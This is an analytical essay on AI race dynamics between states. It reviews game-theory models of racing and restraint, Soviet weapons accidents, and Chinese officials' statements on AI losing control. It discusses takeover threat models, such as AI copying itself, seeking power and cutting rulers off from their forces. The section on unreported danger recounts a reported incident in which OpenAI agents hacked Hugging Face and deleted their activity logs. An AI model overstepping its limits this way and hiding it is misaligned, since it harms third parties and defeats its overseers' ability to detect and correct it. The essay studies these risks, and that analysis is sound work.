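| Same threat, inflated | 30 | 5 | 2F | 30F | 10F | Race |
| Control risk judged correctly | 30 | 20 | 2F | 30F | 40F | Hold back |
| Same control risk, underrated | 30 | 5 | 2F | 30F | 10F | Race |
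| Harm falls mostly on others | 1 | 5 | 0.1F | 1F | 0.5F | Race |

In the first pair of cases, the ruler should race only if b is above 10 points. Threat inflation, which in the Soviet Union often came from agencies that gained from it, pushes his estimate of b above that threshold. In the second pair, he is right about the rival but wrong about his own technology. Both mistakes leave him with the same figures, so he cannot tell from them which one he has made. Better intelligence about the rival would correct the first, and honest reports from his own laboratories would correct the second.

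Leaders can think even a poor weapon is worth its risks when other people bear the harm. Burevestnik and the anthrax work after Sverdlovsk both fit this case. Nobody has shown that Soviet or Russian leaders reasoned this way, but the rule explains how they could have accepted a known danger without strongly fearing the United States. L would have been much larger for warheads that mutinous officers could seize.

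### *Racing to the Precipice*

The simple rule treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models rivals who react to each other. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a level of 0.7 means a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

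A team gets 1 for building a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity". An enmity of 0 means the team does not mind who wins, and an enmity of 1 means a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In the simple rule's terms, enmity is F divided by L, so an enmity of 0.5 means L is twice F.

The model's predictions are Nash equilibria, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. When no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, the chance of disaster is

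1 − µ / (e × n)

Let n be the number of teams, e their enmity and µ the highest ability a team can have. If µ is at least e × n, the chance of losing control is zero. When µ is high, skill matters more than risk-taking.

With full enmity and a µ of 2, two teams both choose total safety and there is no disaster, but with five teams the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The risk rises because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and it is less likely to win against more competitors. Lower enmity always reduces the danger.

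Information about ability can make the race more dangerous. With the same two teams, the formulas give a 33 per cent chance of disaster if each team knows only its own ability, and about 42 per cent if each also knows its rival's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

These results have exceptions. Where teams know only their own abilities and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can reduce the danger, because a weak team that gambles is less likely to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that revealing capabilities can raise or lower the risk, because states in their model compete less when they learn they are far apart. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a weak or only moderately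 hostile laggard waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology, while a capable and very hostile one is more likely to cut corners.

### Does a bigger disaster deter anyone?

Formal work from 2025 and 2026 disagrees about whether a larger L would stop a race. The disagreement is mostly about c.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American think tank RAND, models two countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of developing AGI first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country imposes the same expected cost on both.

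Accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does if (0.5 − x) times the advantage of being first exceeds the expected loss from losing control. This is the simple rule with b equal to 0.5 − x, so if x is 0.2, b is 30 points. When the expected loss is higher than that threshold, mutual restraint becomes stable, but so does mutual acceleration. Once one country has accelerated, both face the full expected loss, and the other cannot reduce it by holding back. Its c is therefore zero, and no L is large enough to deter it.

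*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) compares the payoffs of the country that deploys AGI first and the one that follows. A catastrophe would hurt both equally, so the harm cancels out when a country compares leading with following. Tan calls the conditions in which countries deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region" and shows that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, holding back normally means survival, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

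Tan adds that a country may think its own AI would be safer than its rival's. Racing would then seem to reduce the chance of disaster, so c in the simple rule becomes negative and a larger L is a reason to race.

Tan's result depends on his assumption that the rival is about to deploy an equally unsafe system. He also assumes that safety improves with time, but he leaves out of his comparison the extra time a country might gain through its own restraint. His argument is therefore strongest at the very end of a race, when neither side can influence the other, and much weaker for a government deciding years earlier how fast to go.

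The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different result because a cautious country in its model may still win safely. Each of two states either pauses or races towards superintelligence, and a racer that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. In one case, the states are evenly matched, there is little technological uncertainty, and each state sees its rival's victory as worth nothing to it. If the rival pauses, racing raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to about 82 per cent. That makes b 31.8 points and c 12.3 points, so the state pauses only if L is at least 2.6 times F. If the rival races, b falls only to 27 points but c falls to 2.7, so L has to be nearly ten times F.

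A country that is behind has more reason to race. Under the same assumptions, if the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both made the same choice, the leader pauses and the laggard races when L is between about 2.4 and 4.6 times F. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, but their evidence is mainly open letters, American opinion polls and international safety summits, so it is of little use for judging how an autocrat rates L.

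*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies, but its mechanism could apply to states too. Each company that speeds up adds to a danger they all share, but counts only its own part of the harm. In the paper's main example, three companies racing take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists. A rule binding all three would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 4 per cent.

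Gan attributes most of the racing to competition for the prize rather than to the undercounted harm. This result is partly due to his method, because he assumes how fast the companies race and then sets the strength of the competition to match. His probabilities are also illustrative, and when he lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25 per cent, competition explains less of the difference.

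*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that the risk of losing control also reduces what a country gains by winning. A decisive advantage requires somebody to stay in control of the leading systems. A ruler who thinks only about finishing first will count some outcomes that belong under L as victories.

### What the rule leaves out

Nobody knows b or c for advanced AI. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent on surveys of researchers, and Gan takes his 75 per cent from a scenario. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so two sides may disagree about who is ahead. They also cite analysts who think espionage could make any lead short-lived, which would reduce b.

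The uncertainty matters most when the possible loss is enormous. If L were 100 times F and b were 30 points, the ruler should stop racing once c passed 0.3 points. No government could measure the risk that precisely, so the decision would depend on whose guess the ruler trusted.

The rule also treats a country as one person. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a state's policy results from many internal contests. An organisation that builds a dangerous technology has its own F, such as a lost budget, and may bear little of L. If it also supplies the estimates of b and c, the ruler can calculate correctly and still reach the answer the organisation wants. Ovchinnikov and Smirnov were in roughly this position when they argued for a larger germ weapons programme.

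Finally, the 30 points in the first example last only if the rival does nothing. If two evenly matched countries both speed up, each again has an even chance of winning, so b falls to zero, and both face a greater risk of losing control.

### When both rivals would rather hold back

Two equal rivals would both be better off if neither raced, provided that racing adds any risk. Whether either would be tempted to race alone depends on how b × F compares with c × L. If b × F is greater, each gains by racing while the other holds back, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If c × L is greater, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) and argue that a race to superintelligence would be one. If b is 30 percentage points and c is 5, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma when L exceeds six times F.

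Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms whose payoffs end for good if disaster strikes, and suggest that the model may also apply to states. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop only if the other does. If each sees at once that the other has stopped, both stop in time. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster. Even when they find out fast enough to prevent that, each is tempted to wait for the other to stop first. The result also depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is reckless and will never stop. With little trust, they always race to disaster, and with moderate trust they may either stop in time or race to disaster.

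Information helps in this model because seeing that a rival has stopped makes it safer to stop too, whereas in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model it hurts because knowing that a rival is close behind is a reason to hurry.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let firms slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms race when the risk is low and slow to the pace of safety when it is high. In between, either pattern can hold. Suppose two evenly matched firms are at the limit of what is safe. Racing would raise both firms' profits by 10 per cent a year, while keeping to the pace of safety would raise them by 5 per cent. Both firms then prefer to slow down if racing carries a steady risk of disaster above 5 per cent a year. They may still race, because each could earn more by pulling ahead alone. Pulling ahead is more tempting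 when progress is hidden, since the rival finds out too late to respond.

The RAND model also allows for repeated decisions, in which case restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is still far off, cautious development brings large benefits in the meantime, and each country would respond to cheating by accelerating. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, 2026) finds that adding cumulative existential risk to such a race could create conditions for cooperation.

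The Biological Weapons Convention is a poor example of rivals recognising a shared danger and choosing restraint, though Abraham and colleagues cite it as one. Only one of the two superpowers held back, and the treaty had no inspections to show either side what the other was doing.

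## Does a ruler's own exposure make AI a different gamble?

The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk and the explosion at Nyonoksa killed factory workers, pensioners, soldiers and engineers. The leaders who kept both programmes going were never in danger. An AI system that nobody could correct or stop might also endanger the ruler. It could cut him off from his army and police, feed him false information, or leave him in office without the power to decide anything. Even a dictator who cared nothing for the public would then have a selfish reason to be careful.

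The argument depends on a ruler's exposure, meaning how far the harm from a failure would fall on him personally or on his hold on power. It has five steps:

1. Rulers in the earlier cases accepted dangers that fell mostly on other people.
2. Advanced AI might escape the control of the people who built it.
3. An AI that escaped could take power from the ruler as well.
4. Autocrats want to keep power more than they want almost anything else.
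5. An autocrat will therefore hold back from building AI that he doubts he can control.

Soviet and Russian history supports the first step fairly well. The second and third are predictions about technology that does not yet exist, and experts disagree about them. The fourth is probably true of most dictators who last. The fifth does not follow from the rest, because a ruler who wants above all to keep power can also lose it to a foreign enemy, a coup or an uprising. In the decision rule, exposure makes losing control very bad for the ruler, but it does not determine how likely he thinks that is or what he expects to lose by holding back.

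### Tegmark's version and the Musk story

Max Tegmark is a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has called for a pause in advanced AI development. In a November 2024 CNBC interview, reproduced in Newsio's *China's AI balancing act*, he argued that the United States did not need to persuade China not to build AGI. China's government wants to stay in control, he said, so it would have a reason to refrain even if the United States did not exist.

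Tegmark's reasoning rests on a technical claim he made the month before in his essay *The Hopium Wars*, that people are closer to building AGI than to working out how to control it. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but in what he calls a "suicide race", both sides lose massively once either reaches the finish line. He told Davies (2024) at a technology conference in Lisbon that losing control of AGI would be like walking off a cliff.

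Tegmark thinks restraint can begin without a treaty. He expects the United States and China each to impose safety standards on their own companies, as they already do for medicines and aircraft, and then to press other countries, such as North Korea, to do the same. He would also let both countries go ahead at full speed with "tool AI", his term for controllable systems that help people reach specific goals.

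Tegmark relayed a story, which he attributed to Elon Musk, to show that Chinese officials could see the danger. At a high-level meeting in early 2023, Musk reportedly told officials that if somebody built AGI, China "will not be controlled by the Communist Party, but by the super intelligence". According to Tegmark, the officials reacted strongly, some had never thought about it, and China issued its first AI regulations less than a month later. CNBC asked China's foreign ministry and Tesla about the story and reported no confirmation from either.

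The National's *Elon Musk says China looking to initiate AI regulations* (2023) reports that after visiting Beijing at the end of May, Musk described productive discussions with senior leaders about the risks of AI. In July, on the day he unveiled his own AI company, he said he had warned them that a "digital superintelligence" could take over the country. Tangermann's *Elon Musk Warns Chinese Leaders That AI Could Take Over the Country* quotes him as adding, "I think that did resonate." This was Musk's own impression, and neither report includes confirmation from the Chinese side.

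The supposed effect on Chinese law does not fit the dates. China published the draft rules translated in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023) on 11 April, seven weeks before the visit. *Artificial Intelligence*, a timeline from the German research institute MERICS, dates the final rules to July. The Korea Times' *Musk says China detailed plans to regulate AI* (2023) describes officials telling Musk about their plans, which suggests that much of the information went from the officials to Musk. Tegmark may have had an earlier meeting in mind, but these were not China's first rules. Since 2022, Chinese companies had had to give the government details of the algorithms behind features such as endless video feeds.

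The content of the rules also gives little evidence that China's leaders fear AI taking over. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, said in The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) that Chinese rules focus more heavily on information control and data protection. California's law, by contrast, requires companies to plan for an AI system exceeding human control. China's regulators were protecting the Party's power mainly by controlling what people could read.

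There is better evidence that the Party will restrain technology companies to protect itself. The Diplomat's *Is China Waking Up to the Dangers of AI* (2024) describes how regulators stopped the stock market listing of Jack Ma's financial technology company, Ant Group, and forced it to restructure when it grew too powerful. The article attributes a collapse in start-ups, from more than 51,000 in 2018 to a projected 260 in 2024, to the wider tightening of regulation. Regulation is unlikely to explain the whole fall, but the Party does seem to have accepted some economic damage.

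Ant Group was an easy target, though, because officials knew where its offices were and whom to summon. Carnegie Endowment (2025) dates this "Crackdown Era" from 2020 to late 2022 and describes Chinese AI policy as a cycle driven mainly by economic growth and leaders' confidence in the country's technology. The government then relaxed its controls while the country was catching up. If that account is right, the Party was most willing to restrain its companies when it worried least about being behind.

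### Nuclear war put rulers in danger too

Soviet leaders had already lived with a technology that could kill them, and they built Perimeter because they feared being killed in an American attack. Even so, their own nuclear arsenal kept growing throughout Brezhnev's rule.

In the 2020 Belfer Center essay *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, write that mutual deterrence contributed to the caution that helped prevent a war between great powers for seven decades.

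Rulers' own exposure restrained them from firing nuclear weapons but not from building them, since a missile in its silo threatens its owner only if somebody launches it or an enemy attacks it first. With advanced AI, building the system or connecting it to the outside world could itself be dangerous. The nuclear precedent is therefore weaker evidence against Tegmark than it first appears, because rulers never had to choose between owning nuclear weapons and surviving.

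In the nuclear case, rulers relied heavily on a clear line. A launch is one event that follows an order from the top, and everyone involved knows roughly what it would do. Training a somewhat more capable model gives a ruler no comparable moment at which to stop. Allison and Schmidt looked for an AI equivalent of the stalemate produced by mutual destruction and could not find one.

### Marshal Nedelin's rocket

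Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet rocket forces, was physically exposed to the danger of his own programme. He chaired the commission that supervised testing of the R-16, a new intercontinental missile. Its designer, Mikhail Yangel, promised that it would let the Soviet force launch much more quickly.

The two men wanted to present Khrushchev with a successful launch by 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. According to the rocket designer Boris Chertok's history, as summarised in Air & Space's *The Nedelin Disaster* (2010), the work had been ahead of schedule for a first launch in July 1961 until Nedelin brought the date forward.

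The fullest account is RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*. Crews fuelled the first missile on 23 October at the test range in Kazakhstan. All unessential staff should then have left, but Nedelin, Yangel and about 150 others stayed. The general in charge of the range could not enforce the safety rules in front of his boss. Soon the missile was leaking more than 140 drops of fuel a minute, which managers judged acceptable. A fault in the control panel then burst the seals that kept propellant out of the first stage's fuel lines, after which the rocket could stand fuelled for no more than two days.

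The range commander later said that his team had proposed draining the missile and taking it off the pad, and that their superiors had refused. There was no procedure for draining it, and the corrosive propellant would have made the missile useless for another attempt. By some accounts, Nedelin shouted that there would be no chance for such things in a nuclear war.

On 24 October Nedelin received at least two calls from the Kremlin, possibly from Khrushchev himself, asking when the missile would fly. After another delay, he left an observation post 800 metres away and had himself driven to the pad, where he sat in a chair within 15 to 20 metres of the rocket. Technicians were running tests and launch preparations at the same time. One of them reset a switch that an earlier test had left in the wrong position. This opened a valve and ignited the second-stage engine, whose flame burned through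 the full fuel tank below. Around 250 people were near the rocket, though Yangel had gone for a cigarette and survived.

Estimates of the death toll range from 60 to 150. RussianSpaceWeb counts 92, from an official list of 74 killed at the pad, 16 who died later of their injuries, and two soldiers whose bodies were found afterwards. Newspapers reported that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and officials advised the victims' families to tell the same story. As at Sverdlovsk, doctors had to treat patients without knowing what had harmed them, until they demanded the name of the chemical.

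Nedelin's death is good evidence against a simple form of the exposure argument. He was next to the danger and some warning signs were in plain view, yet his presence made the site less safe because nobody felt able to order him away. The investigators found that the managers had been overconfident. *The Russian R-16 Nedelin Disaster* (Abiin, Maricle-Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2015) likewise traces the accident mainly to a flaw in safety management with cultural and political causes.

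The accident is weaker evidence that rivalry with the United States makes people reckless. The missile was meant to match American ones, but the deadline came from an anniversary. In December 1960 an American Titan I missile also blew up, in California, and nobody was hurt. The Space Review's *A mystery, wrapped in an enigma, surrounding an explosion* points out that the US Air Force limited who could be near a fuelled rocket. Both countries were in the same contest, and that rule accounts for most of the difference in casualties.

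Nedelin was not the ruler either. He risked his life, while Khrushchev, who may have been telephoning him, was safe in Moscow and stood to lose a missile and a marshal. Khrushchev sent Leonid Brezhnev to investigate. Brezhnev announced that the commission would punish nobody because the guilty had already been punished, and the commission recommended resuming tests in November. Tests resumed some months later than planned, but by 1965 the R-16 was the most widely deployed Soviet intercontinental missile. Brezhnev had seen at first hand what a rushed weapons programme could do to the people near it, and about eleven years later he approved the expansion of the germ weapons programme.

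### A rival's AI could also end the regime

Tegmark's essay quotes a plan that would give a Chinese leader good reason to race. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, had proposed that a coalition of democracies "scale quickly" to powerful AI, use it to achieve military superiority, and block its adversaries' access to chips. The adversaries would eventually find it better to stop competing with democracies in return for a share of the benefits. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

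From Beijing, that proposal looks like a plan to make the Party surrender. A ruler who fears losing power has to weigh that risk against the chance that his own AI will escape his control, so his exposure gives him reasons both to build AI and to hold back. The Week's *Will China win the race to become the AI superpower?* cites Putin's 2017 statement that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. A leader who believes that is exposed whether or not he builds the technology.

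Tegmark answers that an uncontrollable AI would overthrow governments on both sides, whoever built it, so building it first protects nobody. This would persuade a ruler only if he were convinced that control would fail. Tegmark notes that American supporters of a race agree that smarter-than-human AI could take over the world, but predict that they will keep control of theirs. A Chinese leader could make the same prediction about his own system. He would then see the American system as the main threat, whether it escaped control or obeyed Washington, and his own as the remedy.

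A threatened government could also sabotage its rival's AI instead of racing or holding back. Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'* reports that Schmidt and two co-authors argued in March 2025 that an American attempt to gain exclusive control of superintelligence could provoke fierce Chinese retaliation, perhaps a cyberattack. Sabotage might appeal to a ruler who feared both his own AI and his rival's, though it would also be dangerous.

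### Danger that seems remote, or that nobody reports

Well-informed people have doubted that AI could escape human control. In 2020 Allison and Schmidt, the latter a former head of Google, wrote that they were sceptical that machines would reverse the relationship between commander and commanded, although they admitted that the line between science fiction and fact was eroding faster than they had imagined. A party secretary could reasonably have shared their doubts.

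Leaders can also remember similar warnings that proved wrong. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told CNBC that people had predicted the internet would threaten Party rule and were all wrong. She expects China to try to dominate AGI while limiting what it may do inside the country. Her argument persuasively explains official confidence, but it is weaker as a forecast, because the controls that worked on the internet might not contain a system that can copy itself elsewhere.

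Even a frightened ruler does not take the daily risks. Programmers, laboratory directors and ministry officials do, and they often have more to gain from a success than he has. At Nedelin's launch pad, the Kremlin asked when the missile would fly, and the technicians decided which safety steps to overlap. Managers of a present-day laboratory can also be unaware of what is happening inside it. In July 2026, during a test of a new model, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*, OpenAI did not know that its agents had broken out until Hugging Face alerted it, and investigators found that the agents had edited and deleted activity logs. A head of state three levels further away would have had no chance of intervening in something the company itself had not noticed.

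A ruler might also lose control without an AI escaping. Allison and Schmidt argue that AI's speed will compel armed forces to adopt it, because a pilot who decides more slowly than his opponent loses. They repeat Henry Kissinger's question of whether small deviations in an AI system could build up over time into catastrophic ones. A reader of Tegmark's essay replied with a passage from a 1959 novel by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, in which two countries hand military planning to rival computers. The machines ask for more data and money. Parliaments lose their say because the other side might pull ahead while they debate, and human control narrows as the machines accumulate knowledge.

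In Lem's fictional story, each step makes sense to the person who takes it. The exposure argument assumes that a ruler chooses between keeping power and risking it, but a ruler like the one in Lem's story never faces that choice. He approves a series of small delegations, and refusing any one of them would look like giving the enemy an advantage. Podvig raised a similar worry about Perimeter, where people who follow the machine's assessment may add little by being there.

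### What AI offers a ruler

AI could also protect rulers from the people who usually overthrow them. Allison and Schmidt call it an "existential priority" for the Chinese Communist Party. They argue that governing 1.4 billion people through one party is enormously difficult, and that AI gives the Party a realistic chance of avoiding the failure Americans have expected of authoritarian governments since the Soviet collapse. They describe opposition from within as Xi's most serious threat and suggest he could keep the Party's 90 million members loyal much as Amazon keeps its subscribers, by using data to learn what people want and to catch those who break the rules.

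Some concrete evidence supports the essay. The Party gave China's four leading facial recognition companies access to a database of more than 1.4 billion photographs of citizens. The Week, writing in 2024 or later, described AI as integral to the state's system of surveillance and repression. When Musk told two American congressmen in 2023 that the Chinese were on "team humanity", one of them, Mike Gallagher, replied that China's leaders would use AI as an instrument of total control.

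AI could be even more attractive to a ruler who fears a coup. The KGB was able to isolate Gorbachev in 1991 because officers cooperated or stood aside. Software that watches officers for signs of disloyalty, or does some of their work, would reduce the number of people a ruler has to trust, but he would then depend on the software and whoever maintains it.

Allison and Schmidt wrote to alarm Americans into competing harder, and they cite no internal Party document that calls AI a matter of survival. The applications they describe, such as cameras and data analysis, are also what Tegmark would call tool AI. A cautious dictator could in principle buy the surveillance systems and refuse anything that might act on its own. In practice that limit would be hard to maintain, because the systems become more useful to the ruler as he gives them more power. In a fast-moving plot, a system that can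 also suspend suspicious officers' access or move troops is more useful than one that only flags those officers.

### Would fear lead to an agreement?

In September 2026 China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, warned publicly that runaway AI could threaten Party control. Daniel Remler, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, replied in the Los Angeles Times that the Party would of course dislike an uncontrollable AI undermining its rule. But he called it "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing would see the risk as an international problem needing a negotiated solution, particularly while it felt it was at a disadvantage.

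Read together, Allison and Schmidt's essay and Remler's reply describe a government that could want AI badly, fear losing control of it, and still see no reason to bargain. It could manage that fear at home through licensing, censorship and inspections, whereas an agreement to slow down would lock it into second place behind a country it distrusts.

Remler's objection weakens Tegmark's argument less, because Tegmark never claimed that fear would produce a treaty first. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, also saw the disadvantage differently, telling the same newspaper that China appeared more willing to discuss an agreement as it fell behind its American competitors. Both views make sense, because a country that is behind gains from any deal that slows the leader and loses from one that freezes the gap. Whether Beijing expected to gain or lose would depend on the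 terms, and American officials doubted that they could verify or enforce any terms.

Allison and Schmidt recalled that in 1945 President Truman asked his secretary of war, Henry Stimson, to consider sharing the American atomic monopoly with the Soviet Union. The effort failed, but they thought the risks of an AI race justified exploring something similar, even as they urged the United States to win.

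### When exposure would hold a ruler back

Exposure could still restrain an autocrat if he could see the danger, received honest reports about it, and had a rival who was also holding back.

To make a ruler cautious, a visible danger has to look like a threat to him personally. Nedelin knew the rocket was leaking but thought the leak was an ordinary technical problem. The Hugging Face attack was also visible, but it harmed a company, and a government could treat it as cybercrime. An incident in which AI systems interfered with a state's own police or military communications would be much harder to dismiss, though by then the ruler might be less able to respond.

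Whether a ruler hears the truth depends on who reports to him. The managers of the Soviet germ programme decided what Gorbachev learned, and the people who knew the safety rules on Nedelin's launch pad were afraid to apply them to a marshal. Chinese debate about AI is more open. Zeng Yi, a Chinese expert invited to an event by the US senator Bernie Sanders, agreed there that rapid and uncontrolled AI development poses a substantial threat to the human race, according to a transcript published by Pekingnology, a newsletter about China. Public warnings like his can reach a ruler without passing through the agencies that run the projects, but they do not tell him what is going wrong inside a particular Chinese laboratory, which he would need to know to stop it.

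The third condition depends on Washington, where officials and companies have mostly argued the other way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded to the Sanders event by writing that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, said in September 2026, "You cannot do safety from second place." Americans would also lose their government and companies if AI escaped everyone's control, but that exposure has not persuaded them to stop. Tegmark thinks each country should stop for its own sake, whether or not its rivals do. He would be right about a ruler who was certain that uncontrolled AI would destroy him whoever built it, but a ruler who put the chance at one in ten would want to know what the Americans were doing.

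## What do Chinese leaders say about losing control of AI?

Chinese officials have warned in print since 2024 that AI might escape human control, and Xi Jinping has told foreign audiences that humans must keep control of it. But the most detailed public statement by a Chinese security chief is about people using AI against the Party. Press reports have sometimes confused these two fears, which call for different policies.

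### The regulator's safety frameworks

In September 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversaw the release of an AI safety framework. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, this was the first time China had explicitly described a loss-of-control scenario. The drafters said they could not rule out that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control. Most of this matches what Western researchers mean by loss of control, but self-awareness isn't a necessary part of it, since a system could resist correction without being conscious.

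The regulator released an expanded version in September 2025. The scenario now began with a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, which would leave little time to react for regulators who write rules after problems appear. The framework also added a governing principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control", so preventing what had been listed as a remote hazard became a stated policy aim. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, and mentioned AI "breaking loose".

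By 2026 officials were also using "loss of control" for more ordinary problems. In May the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The guidelines listed "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official in the regulator's cybersecurity bureau, described five kinds of AI risk at a press conference, according to *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news site Jiemian. Jiemian indexed the report under "loss of control", "agents" and "permissions". An agent that exceeds its permissions is outside its user's control, but somebody can usually still shut it down. More frequent use of the phrase is therefore weak evidence that officials increasingly fear an AI takeover.

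### Xi in Shanghai and Washington

Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. He asked how people should get along with machines once they begin to think, and how to guarantee safety once algorithms take part in decisions. According to Reuters, he said the authorities should pay close attention to both "intrinsic" and "derivative" risks, apparently meaning dangers in the technology itself and dangers that follow from its use. He said AI should "always remain under human control".

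The conference also served Chinese diplomacy. The World AI Cooperation Organization launched there with 29 countries as founding members. *Adapting to Change, Acting by Circumstances* (2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, presents the organisation as a core platform for governing AI worldwide. It also promises developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and criticises governments that cite national security to refuse cooperation on AI, a complaint clearly aimed at Washington.

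Xi repeated the message at the White House on 24 September, saying that China and the United States had the capability and responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control" (Los Angeles Times, *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI*). An American official told the newspaper that Xi's remarks reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology.

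Donald Trump gave two incompatible accounts of the Chinese position. Before the meeting, he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Afterwards, according to Antena 3's Romanian report *SUA și China nu vor colabora pentru dezvoltarea AI*, he said the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead. The second account fits Xi's public remarks better, though he never asked the United States to stop. Xi said competition should be "a race of catching up with one another", which implies that China would keep competing.

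### What Chen Yixin wrote

On 13 September, eleven days before the summit, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on AI in *China Cyberspace*, the regulator's magazine. The Los Angeles Times reported that he warned that runaway AI could threaten Party control. In a report that Infobae published in Spanish, Lily Kuo of The New York Times interpreted the article differently, contrasting Chen's fears for the Party's hold on power with the American debate about AI escaping human control.

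Kuo is right. JRJ, a Chinese financial news site, carried the passage in which Chen sets out six risks.

| Risk | What Chen describes | Where the danger comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Fake videos and automated accounts that spread political rumours cheaply | "Hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives |
| Cyberattack | American models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which make it easier to find and exploit software flaws | Some states and organisations |
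| Espionage and leaks | Automated collection of Chinese data, and Chinese users putting sensitive material into foreign AI products | Foreign spies and careless users |
| Technological monopoly | Trade blacklists, technology controls and closed-source systems | Unnamed countries, evidently led by the United States |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible | Poorly regulated systems |
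| Warfare | The use of AI in the American and Israeli conflict with Iran | Whichever side has the better algorithms |

None of the six is an AI system escaping the control of the people who built it. The fifth comes closest, since an opaque algorithm can be hard to correct, but Chen's concerns there are bias, misuse of personal data and laws that lag behind the technology. Under espionage, he mentions popular open-source agents nicknamed "lobsters", but the danger he describes is an outsider taking over a user's device through the agent.

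Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) supports this reading, noting that Chen views the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry. Catherine Thorbecke makes the same point in a Straits Times opinion column, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), writing that Beijing's more immediate nightmare is that the technology will help people tear society apart.

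The danger Chen describes could still affect the ruler personally. Kyle Chan told Kuo that officials worry about a faked video spreading quickly, such as one in which Xi appears to make an announcement he never made. An enemy with good software can therefore threaten a ruler, as can software that nobody controls.

### Why fear of an adversary's AI argues for speed

A ruler who fears that his own AI will escape has a reason to slow down or restrict what he builds. If he fears an adversary's AI, he has a reason to catch up, because every month he is behind leaves him more exposed. In the decision rule, the first fear raises the expected harm from racing, and the second raises the harm from falling behind.

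Three of Chen's risks (cyberattack, monopoly and warfare) would get worse if China fell further behind. A country with weak models will struggle to find flaws in its own networks before a stronger rival does. Chen accordingly called for more research on basic AI theory, chips, development frameworks and application software, and for faster construction of data and computing networks, according to *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, a report in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. Chan also took the article to mean that China needed to move faster and use AI to repair its own vulnerabilities.

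Chen's opening shows the same priorities. He calls AI "the main arena of global technological competition", then describes innovation as the primary driving force and security as the baseline requirement (translated in Cowhig, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026).

Fake videos and leaks call instead for closer supervision of how people use AI, which Chen also asks for, under firm Party leadership. Such supervision restricts users far more than it restricts laboratories, so he can demand tighter control and faster development in the same article without contradicting himself.

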